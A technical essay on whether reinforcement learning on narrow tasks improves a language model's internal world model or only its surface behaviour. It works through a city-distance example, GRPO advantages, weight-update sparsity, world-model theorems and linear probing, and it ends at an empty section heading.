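# Does reinforcement learning on narrow tasks improve a language model's world model or only its surface behaviour?

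## What it would mean for training to improve a world model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers train it in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it computes) so that it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. In the process, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how events tend to unfold. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example answers supplied by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, compares each answer with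 several others to the same question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes SFT as teaching formatting and the basics of following instructions, and RL as raising performance in domains where a program can check the answer.

Much RL targets a narrow task, meaning one kind of question with one scoring rule. The model's score on that task usually rises, but researchers disagree about why. The model may now represent the world more accurately, which would help it on other tasks too. Or training may have changed only its surface behaviour, meaning the format, style, length or habitual content of its answers. These can change without the model gaining better information about the world.

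For example, a developer could train a model to estimate distances between cities, rewarding it more the closer its estimate is to the true distance. Training might reduce the model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) from 1,000 km to 500 km. We cannot tell from this improvement alone what changed inside the network.

### Representations and world models

A language model converts the word "Lisbon" into one or more vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them through layers that update them with information from the surrounding text. These changing numbers are the model's internal activity. A representation is a pattern in that activity that encodes something. If the same simple formula recovers latitude from the activity at "Lisbon", "Oslo" and "Lima", then the model represents latitude. Researchers call such a fitted formula a probe.

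"World model" has several meanings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition meant to be tested by experiment. An observation function α turns a world W into input data X, such as text. The first part of the network, f₁, maps X to internal activity Z, which the rest of the network turns into an output. A world model is a simplified picture M of the world, together with a simple function g that computes M from Z. The test is whether g(Z) matches the result of applying a modelling function φ directly to the world, that is, whether φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

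For the cities, W is the Earth, X is the text of the question, Z is the network's activity at a city's name, and M is a point on a globe. The function φ amounts to looking the city up in an atlas. If g gives approximately the same point, the network contains a map.

Both φ and g have to be simple. With a complicated enough g, a researcher could extract almost anything from the activity, and the result would reveal more about g than about the network. Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function reads it straight from the input, "emergent" if no such function reads it from the output, and "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. A "local" world model holds only for some kinds of input, and they suspect this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. A city map in the distance model would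 plausibly count as emergent, since a single distance does not determine where either city is. It is harder to establish that a map is learned, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough picture of geography. Finding coordinates inside a language model therefore does not show where the structure came from.

A linear readout can show that a network's features contain information, but showing that the network uses that information takes a different experiment. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout of a network's features predicted the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections that were not used to fit it, with an R² of 0.988 out of a maximum of 1. The same readout on a network with random weights reached about 0.5, so training had added a lot of structure, but a fair amount was readable before training. The readout did not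 show that the network used those coordinates; the evidence for causal use of spatial information comes from a separate experiment in the same work.

This definition concerns a model's internals, not its accuracy. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. It seems unhelpful to say that such a table models the game. Similarly, a table of city distances would give the right answer for every listed pair but be useless for anything else.

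A model can also organise what it knows in ways that fall between a table and a globe. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 language models, with no fine-tuning for the task, short prompts that stated two relationships among three people or things. They then altered the models' internal activity to find out how the relationships were stored. The models stored them mainly as pairwise links and combined the links when a question required it, instead of placing everything in one coordinate system. Models may handle relationships given in a prompt differently from geography learned in pretraining, but they can evidently make correct inferences without a global map.

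Other writers use the term more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Almost any useful knowledge about cities would qualify. In RL research, the term more often means a model that predicts what comes next. In *World Models* (2018), for example, a large network learned a compressed representation of a game environment over space and time, and a small controller used it to choose actions.

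*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices alone determine an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. The error in each recovered probability P is at most √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a goal and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Success at longer goals therefore requires a more accurate model. The paper also proves that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even optimal choices determine nothing useful about how the environment works. Estimating a distance is a one-step task, so the theorem gives no reason to think that success at it requires a predictive model, though it does not rule one out.

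For judging the effects of training, it is useful to combine these ideas and define a world model as a set of internal representations that track the state of things and how it changes, and that the network uses for more than one task. In the distance example, only the state matters, because cities don't move. The requirement of more than one task matters most there, because a map used only for distance questions is hard to distinguish from a table of distances.

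### Four explanations for a smaller error

The distance model may have learned only the expected format and the typical range of answers. Suppose it could already estimate many distances accurately but often gave them in miles. A scorer who read those replies as kilometres would find them about 38% too low, and learning to answer in kilometres would remove that error without improving the model's underlying estimates. Learning the typical range can also reduce error. If a model gives the average distance for every pair, its typical error equals the spread of the true distances, which may be only several hundred kilometres if most training pairs lie within one continent.

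Another possibility is that the model retrieves stored facts more reliably. Pretraining text states the distance from Paris to London many times and gives coordinates for many towns. Perhaps the model used to produce the right figure in one attempt out of five and now does in four out of five. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to reliably produce a fact or use an ability it already has.

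Training may instead have corrected a constant bias. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the square of the scatter (the standard deviation) around that average. If the model's estimates ran 866 km short on average, with a scatter of 500 km, its typical error was √(866² + 500²), or 1,000 km. Adding 866 km to every answer would halve that error without making the model any better at telling near pairs from far ones. Answering in miles also biases the estimates, so the boundaries between these kinds of improvement are not sharp. If the scoring rule also covers a stated margin of error, better-judged confidence can likewise raise the score without making the model better at telling near pairs from far ones.

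Finally, the internal map may have become more accurate. The activity at "Kampala" would now encode a position closer to the city's true location, and the network would compute distances from that position.

In clean cases these explanations make different predictions.

| What changed | City pairs absent from training | Compass direction between two cities | Reading of the internal map |
|---|---|---|---|
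| Format and typical range | Error falls if the new distances resemble the old ones, but not for unusually near or far pairs | No change | No change |
| Retrieval of stored facts | Error falls for well-documented pairs, and little for obscure ones | Improves only if the model now recalls positions, not just distances | Stored positions stay the same, though they may show more clearly while the model answers |
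| Constant bias or confidence | Average bias shrinks everywhere, and the order of pairs from near to far stays the same | No change | No change |
| A more accurate map | Error falls for new pairings of the trained cities, obscure ones included | Should improve | Cities lie closer to their true positions |

Training on distances may not improve answers to compass questions, because distances fix a map only up to rotation and reflection. Mirroring the whole globe, for example, leaves every distance the same. A network that learned geography from distances alone could therefore have a perfect map without representing which way is north. A pretrained model already represents direction to some extent, so more accurate positions should help it answer compass questions, though this isn't guaranteed. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) trained a small model by next-token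 prediction, not RL, and found that new cities learned through distances remained usable only for distances.

Models can also get directions right without a good map. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) report in *GPSBench* that models placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, by applying the rule that Canadian cities lie north of American ones. Portland is actually farther north. This crude rule still gives the right answer for many pairs of cities, so a compass test should include pairs for which it fails.

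Truong and colleagues also fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-30B, on supervised examples of all 17 tasks in their benchmark. Its score on polygon areas rose from 0 to 26%, but its accuracy on compass directions between named cities fell from 43% to 23%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among four options. A developer who tested only areas would have concluded that the model's grasp of geography had improved.

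How much an elicitation account can explain depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) found a correlation of 0.92 between a language model's distance estimates and the true distances. But when Truong and colleagues gave 14 more recent models a pair of coordinates and asked for the place, the models named the right country about 81% of the time and the right city only 7%. Pretraining seems to give models a coarse map, and RL might either refine that map or help models use it more reliably.

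Supervised fine-tuning, at least, can link a new name to geographic knowledge that a model already has. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned models on distances and directions between known cities and places identified only by a code number. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They did worse on distances under 2,000 km, which the training data left out, probably because the same examples had also accustomed them to producing larger numbers.

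### What researchers expect RL to add

One view is that RL mainly elicits what a model learned in pretraining. The publisher Manning's summary of a textbook on RL from human feedback describes this "elicitation" view, on which base models already contain much knowledge and capability, and later training shapes it into useful behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from giving models repeated attempts at the same problems. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a finding by Yue and colleagues that a model does far better on its first try after RL, but the original model often solves the same problems if given enough tries. The forum post *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* draws on several such papers to argue that RL changes what a model tends to do more than what it can represent. Commenters objected that longer RL runs had expanded models' abilities, and that the game-playing system AlphaZero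 reached superhuman play from no knowledge at all. The post's writer conceded that self-play results do not fit the account, and guessed that board games may require fewer new concepts.

A second camp expects sustained or varied RL to add ability. *KARL* (2026), on agents that search for information, reports that after three rounds of RL the model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. This large gain does not establish that the original would never have succeeded with more attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses "capability expansion" only for solving problems that the original model cannot solve with any number of attempts, and treats greater reliability on solvable problems as a separate effect. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that RL can help create ability,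 but attributes this to the combination of rewards with search, interaction or new information. Even a real expansion need not involve a better world model, because an agent can become better at searching while its picture of the world stays the same.

A bolder hypothesis, which has circulated on online forums, is that scaling up RL improves the world model itself. The argument is that rewarding only the final answer makes the network less likely to memorise any particular line of reasoning, and that training weeds out inconsistent beliefs because they lead to wrong answers. If so, the model should make fewer false statements even when it answers without reasoning first. Zhu likewise suggests that training through interaction can strengthen a language model's implicit world model. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but its supporters mostly cite good performance on unfamiliar questions,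 which could also come from using existing knowledge more reliably.

Reward also does not always favour accurate beliefs. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working for good, then applied RL. For a rule that rarely changes, the pretrained models chose the alternative tool with 22% probability after one failure, when the ideal belief was 21%. RL cut that probability to 10%. After two failures, RL raised it from 56% to 77%, when the ideal was 57%. The models earned more reward, but their probabilities moved away from the true odds. These are probabilities of choices, so the network may still represent the odds accurately internally. RL also changed more than a surface habit in one run, where the model became far more likely to switch tools on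 an obstacle where it had never tried switching during RL.

Qu argues that the answer to the dispute depends on the state of the model before RL, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar view as the current consensus. In the city example, if a model sometimes produces the right distance, RL can amplify that behaviour. If it can recall coordinates and apply the distance formula but almost never does both in one answer, it has to learn to combine them, and RL can reinforce the combination only when an attempt succeeds. If it doesn't know where Kampala is, on Qu's account it may need supervised training or further pretraining first.

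More than one of the four explanations can be true at once. Du, Tang and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with RL (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026), and most of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. Over the next 2,000 steps, the share of problems the model answered correctly, regardless of format, rose from 30% to 41%.

The question is therefore how much of the improvement comes from a better world model. In the city example, the mean squared error fell from 1,000,000 to 250,000 square kilometres. If training removed a constant bias of 700 km, that accounts for 490,000 of the 750,000 reduction, or about two thirds. The remaining third is reduced scatter, which could come from better recall or from a better map. The average error alone cannot show how much each contributed, but compass questions and readings of the model's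 internal activity might.

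## What a reward signal can and cannot change in a network

RL could in principle produce any of the four changes in the distance model, from answering in kilometres to moving Kampala on the internal map. Which ones it produces depends largely on the answers the model happens to give during training and how finely the scoring rule distinguishes them.

### One update, step by step

A training step starts with a question x, to which the model samples several complete answers, called rollouts. The algorithm converts each answer's reward into an advantage A, which is positive for answers that did better than expected and negative for answers that did worse. It then moves the weights θ in the direction of the policy gradient:

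∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and E is an average over questions and sampled answers. The gradient ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which a small weight change raises the log probability of y fastest. The update therefore makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

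In the usual form of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the distance model recalls two sets of coordinates correctly but makes an arithmetic error and gives a wrong distance, the update discourages the correct recall as much as the error. Training favours correct recall only over many answers, because it appears more often in the ones that succeed.

SFT uses almost the same formula as RL. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) shows that SFT raises the log probability of answers from an outside source and has no advantage term, while RL trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of bad ones. An SFT example for the distance task contains the true distance, but in RL the true distance appears only if the model produces it. Apart from the questions, the scores are the only outside information in RL.

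Earlier RL methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and uses the average of the group instead, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. For G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Take eight answers, of which one is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. (The exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, a point that *OR Else* (2026) raises. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

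If four of the eight answers had been correct, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a lone correct answer gets a much larger advantage than one of several. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Some researchers have proposed removing the division by the standard deviation, but that also weakens the signal from rare successes.

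GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. Once a token with a positive advantage has become, say, 20% more likely than when the model sampled it, the algorithm stops raising its probability. Many versions add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities differ from those of a fixed reference model.

If none or all of the eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. If the run includes a KL penalty, only the penalty still acts on that question, and it pulls the model back towards the reference model.

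### Rare answers

The chance that an answer with probability 0.01 appears at least once in eight samples is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, the model learns nothing from the reward about that answer. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers gives no signal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. The model must give an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers before it has produced both a right and a wrong one, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

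| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups of eight that give a signal | Average number of answers until right and wrong have both appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 3 |
| 10% | 57% | 10 |
| 1% | 8% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |

Developers can work around some of this waste. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra questions and discards those where the model's answers are all right or all wrong, so that every question in the batch provides a signal. But this filtering can't create a gradient on a question the model never answers correctly, which matters a good deal for facts that never appear in its samples.

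This limit applies to one question at a time. The same weights produce the answers to all questions, so training on easy pairs of cities can raise the chance of success on hard ones. If a model learns to recall coordinates and apply the distance formula for Paris and London, it may begin to succeed on pairs where it previously always guessed.

Another remedy is to reward variety. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, note that GRPO makes no progress when the starting model almost never samples a rewarded answer. They add a bonus for answers whose internal activity differs from that of the others in the group. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts per problem as it did with 256 after ordinary GRPO training. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective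 Questions* (2025) likewise shows that mixing a diversity score into the reward keeps the advantages from vanishing when all answers are equally right or wrong. Such a bonus helps the model find correct answers, but it doesn't measure correctness, so when every answer in a group is wrong, it favours the unusual ones over the less mistaken ones.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and graded rewards

A graded reward solves much of this problem for numerical estimates. Suppose two cities are 2,000 km apart, and the model's eight estimates miss by 100, 200, 300, up to 800 km. If only the exact distance earns a reward, every estimate gets zero and the model learns nothing. If the reward is instead minus the error, the mean is −450 and the standard deviation about 229. The model then gets a signal even from wrong answers, because their advantages range from +1.53 for the best estimate to −1.53 for the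 worst.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so only the relative errors within the group matter. Eight estimates that missed by 1 to 8 km would get the same advantages as eight that missed by 100 to 800 km. The algorithm therefore corrects trivial errors as strongly as serious ones, unless the developer changes the normalisation or stops rewarding precision beyond some point. Rewards for stated probabilities are also graded, and they raise the further question of which scoring rule to use.

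Training on a graded reward can improve the model's map, but it can also just make the model guess longer or shorter distances in general. If all eight estimates are too short, the longest gets the highest reward, and the update makes longer estimates more likely. On that one question, a general tendency to guess longer would be rewarded just as much as a corrected position for Kampala. Over many questions, the rewards can differ. If the model places Kampala too far north, its distances to some cities come out too short and to others too long. Updates towards longer and shorter answers then largely cancel, while updates towards a better position add up. But memorising a separate correction for each training pair would earn the same reward as a better map, so even a varied set of questions doesn't guarantee that the map improves.

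### Where the change goes

The probability of an answer depends on weights throughout the network, and the policy gradient algorithm computes a gradient for all of them, not only for those in the last layers, where one might expect the network to handle format and style. If moving the network's internal position for Kampala would make good answers more likely, training adjusts the weights that determine that position.

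The reward signal changes only the computations that affect the answer. If the model answers from a remembered figure without using its internal map, changing the map wouldn't change the answer, so the gradient for the map is close to zero. RL is therefore more likely to improve a map the model already uses for the task than to make it start using one.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The RL figures include several methods, such as DPO, that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. The changed weights were spread almost evenly over the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated one RL run on mathematics, training only the weights that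 had changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2% on a test, against 69.8% for the model from the first run.

The paper attributes the effect mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, whereas DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference.

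Later work traces this sparsity to the number format used in training. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit format, the model performed the same but the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why, using GRPO runs on five models. At each step about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the stored 16-bit values stayed the same. The 16-bit format, BF16, can't record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, but at the learning rates typical of RL one step moves it by about 0.000003, so it needs some 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which these steps accumulate,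 which is why far more than 1% of the weights differ by the end of a run.

Two other engineering papers report similar results. *AuroraRL* (2026) found changes in every layer, but under 1% of stored weights changed per step for most of an 800-step run. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured a 30-billion-parameter model under five RL set-ups and traced the small share of changed weights to the conversion between number formats. The share that visibly changed rose to 2.4% with another 16-bit format that has more finely spaced values.

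Even so, RL and SFT do seem to change networks differently. Using a measure adapted to the 16-bit format, *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Part of this gap may come from the lower learning rates that RL needs to stay stable. But SFT also considerably rotated the main directions of each weight matrix, those along which it amplifies its input most, while RL hardly rotated them; the forum post *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* gives the rotations as roughly 50 degrees for SFT and 5 for RL. The contrast held for two copies of one model that had reached similar mathematics scores, one through SFT and the other through RL.

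Separate RL runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights, even with different data. When Zhu and colleagues scrambled the weights of two layers without changing the network's outputs, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. The structure left by pretraining evidently influences which weights RL changes.

We can't tell from any of these measurements whether the world model improved. A change in surface behaviour, such as giving distances in kilometres instead of miles, might involve small changes in every layer, while a change to the world model, such as correcting the location of one city, might take a few weights in the middle of the network. But the results make it unlikely that a typical RL run rebuilds a model's knowledge from scratch.

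### Why the model stays close to where it started

The change in a model's outputs is more informative than the number of altered weights. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, once with SFT and once with GRPO, which used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They repeated this with dozens of settings and tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. As the RL models improved at the new task, their benchmark scores stayed nearly the same. The SFT models also improved, but their benchmark scores fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

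The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much each model forgot. A simple curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification network. Training on the model's own answers kept the divergence low. A variant of RL that ignored wrong answers kept the model just as close to the original, while a method that used wrong answers from another model moved it about as far as SFT did. In the small network, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage does not come from the reward itself.

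Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that if answers are simply right or wrong, discarding the wrong ones and keeping the rest in proportion gives the always-right distribution closest to the original. Suppose the distance model is right 20% of the time, 15% by recalling a stored figure and 5% by computing from coordinates. Discarding the wrong answers leaves a model that recalls 75% of the time and computes 25%. It is right five times as often, but the ratio between its two methods is unchanged, and a method it never used still has a probability of zero.

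This is an idealised picture of RL. The proof that policy gradients end up at this closest solution assumes that the family of models has a mathematical property that neural networks lack. Sampling noise also tends to amplify whichever method happens to succeed early. Small changes in output don't imply small changes in the representations. Shenfeld and colleagues found that internal activity drifted during training, though the drift predicted forgetting poorly.

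### How many bits a reward carries

The amount a model can learn from scores is also limited. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, and reaches that maximum only when both results are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average falls to 0.08 bits. A 200-token SFT example carries 200 bits if the model's average loss on it is one bit per token.

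The four changes in the distance model need very different amounts of information. Choosing kilometres over miles takes one bit. Finding a constant correction between −1,000 and +1,000 km, to the nearest 50 km, takes five or six bits. Placing a city in the right 100 km square on the Earth's surface takes about 16 bits, so a map of 1,000 cities takes about 16,000 bits, or under 7,000 if the model already knows the right 1,000 km square for each city. Judging by these rough figures, early gains from RL will probably come mostly from format, habits and better use of existing knowledge.

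The limit is not prohibitive. An RL run can easily include hundreds of thousands of answers, and a graded reward carries more than one bit per answer. Actual algorithms extract much less than the maximum, but in principle the scores could provide enough information to learn a fairly good map.

Experiments with small adapters fit this argument. Training an adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adjusts only a small set of added ones. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and others that found even rank-one adapters can match full RL training. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, such an adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. What RL taught those models evidently fit into few numbers, as one would expect if RL mostly selected among existing abilities, though an adapter that small could also hold a modest amount of new knowledge.

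### When success requires a world model

Richens and colleagues prove that success at enough multi-step goals implies that an agent has a model of its environment. Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rules that stay the same over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and it must succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to a certain length. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or how it was trained.

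The proof recovers the environment's rules from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a lever releases a ball 30% of the time. The agent's first action commits it to getting either at most k balls in 100 pulls or more than k. A competent agent chooses "more" when k is 20 and "at most" when k is 40. Its choice switches when k is around 30, which reveals the probability. Repeating the procedure for every state and action yields a complete model of how the environment responds.

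The theorem guarantees an error below 0.07 for a probability of 0.3 when the agent falls at most 10% short of the best possible success rate and the goals have 101 sub-goals. With 10,001 sub-goals, the error is below 0.007. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. But an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if the goals refer only to what it observes and not to the true state.

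The theorem doesn't apply to a short-sighted agent because its choices reveal too little. If it prefers one action to another, the chances of success could be 90% and 80%, or 20% and 10%. The theorem doesn't apply to a narrow agent either, because nobody can offer it the necessary bets. An agent that pursues a single goal may succeed through a fixed routine, and its behaviour reveals nothing about the parts of the environment that the routine never touches. The distance model is both short-sighted and narrow. Even when the theorem applies, it describes the finished agent, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge came from RL or from pretraining.

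The theorem also shows that an agent "contains" a world model only in a fairly weak sense. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. A full table of distances between cities contains a map in the same sense, because anyone could reconstruct the cities' relative positions from it.

### Distinctions that earn no reward

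The converse argument is that reward reinforces only distinctions that affect it. If two internal pictures of the world lead to the same answers on every training question, they receive the same reward, so the policy gradient does not favour the more accurate one. For example, if a board game had a button that won the game immediately, the best strategy would be to press it on the first move, and a player who did so would gain nothing from representing the board. Chess endgame tables are a real example. They give perfect moves for every position with only a few pieces left, without any of the concepts that people use to understand chess.

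Zhu argues that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. A distinction that doesn't affect the reward produces no gradient toward learning or forgetting it. For instance, a distance reward doesn't depend on which language people speak in Kampala. If training on that reward makes the model forget the language, it is because the updates also alter weights that serve other purposes.

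The steady benchmark scores in Shenfeld and colleagues' RL runs suggest that these side effects are usually small in large pretrained models, though much longer training might increase them. A network that starts from random weights has no earlier knowledge to preserve. Neither does a small model trained only to copy the large model's distance estimates, and such a model could match every estimate without encoding anything else about the cities.

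## Reading a model's knowledge from its internal activity

To find out whether RL improved the distance model's internal map, researchers most often start with a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to read city locations from the distance model. We collect a few thousand city names with known coordinates, run each name through the model, and record the activity at the name's last token in one layer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this is typically a list of 4,096 numbers. We set some of the cities aside and use the rest to find weights that turn the 4,096 numbers into a latitude and a longitude. If A holds the activity, with one row per city, and Y holds the true coordinates, ridge regression chooses the weights W that minimise

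‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the probe's squared error. The second penalises large probe weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training cities. The language model's weights stay fixed.

Finally, we apply W to the cities we set aside and compare the predicted coordinates with the true ones from an atlas. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that gives every city the average position scores 0.

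The best-known example is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which probed Llama-2 models that had only been pretrained. Its six datasets included 39,585 places around the world and 28,389 newspaper headlines. On held-out items, probes of the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died, and 0.36 for places in New York City. Probes of larger models scored higher. Within a model, scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

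Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but they also raised a serious doubt. A model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could supply the geography by learning one position per country. To test this, they refitted the probe with each country left out in turn. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. Leaving out the place's country raised this share from 7% to 16%, where guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position.

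### How much of the map comes from word statistics

Later work confirmed the scores but qualified what they mean. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, against about 0.87 for Llama-2-7B. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which already identify the right place, reached 0.79. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theory of why this works, in which simple correlations between words are enough to make word vectors arrange places on a curved sheet and historical dates along a curve. A linear probe can easily read coordinates from these shapes.

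The language model had a clear advantage, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the article vectors. But most of this advantage came from putting places in the right country. A predictor that gives every place the average position of its country reaches an R² of at least 0.96, higher than any of the models. Within countries, Llama-2-7B ordered places rather poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

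Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. The more important lesson for judging RL is that R² is a coarse measure, because only 3% to 4% of the variation in coordinates lies within countries. If the predicted coordinates already placed every city at the average position for its country, perfecting them could raise R² by only about 0.04. A comparison before and after RL should therefore also report errors in kilometres and the ordering of cities within countries.

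### What a good score leaves open

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels have no connection to language, so the probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its score on the real task and its score on the random labels.

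A linear probe trained to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because this second probe could memorise almost any labelling, its high score on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo.

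Measuring selectivity can also reverse a comparison based on accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer was more accurate only because it makes words easier to tell apart. RL could have a similar effect, which would raise the probe's score without improving the model's knowledge of geography.

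*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true coordinates among the cities, refits the probe ten times as a control, and reports 1 − (probe error / average control error). If the real probe misses by 800 km and the control probes miss by 4,000 km on average, the result is 0.8.

Learning where countries are helps a probe locate cities outside its training data, but memorising city names doesn't. A more demanding control would move each country, with all its cities, to a random place on the globe. If a probe trained on these false positions predicts them for new cities almost as well as the original probe predicted the true ones, the original probe is mostly reading country membership. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes of internal states along a chain of reasoning. It gives every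 state at the same position in the chain the same random label, to check whether a probe could succeed just by reading the position.

Control scores also need some caution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that they measure the probe alone only if the representation doesn't help it fit the random labels. In practice, a representation that clearly distinguishes words makes any labelling easier to memorise.

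The name "Kampala" identifies the city, so any activity that preserves the name contains information about the city's location in a trivial sense. When researchers report that a model encodes more information about location after training, they usually mean that a simple probe can extract more of it.

A model may not use information even when a probe can easily read it. Toshniwal, Livescu and colleagues (2022) note that probes could recover the state of the world described in simple procedural texts, but tests of the models' own predictions suggested that the models either did not capture that state or did not use it. A probe can also miss knowledge that the model has, because it detects only what researchers fit it to detect. If RL taught the distance model about road networks, a probe for latitude and longitude could miss the change.

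### Changing the activity to see what follows

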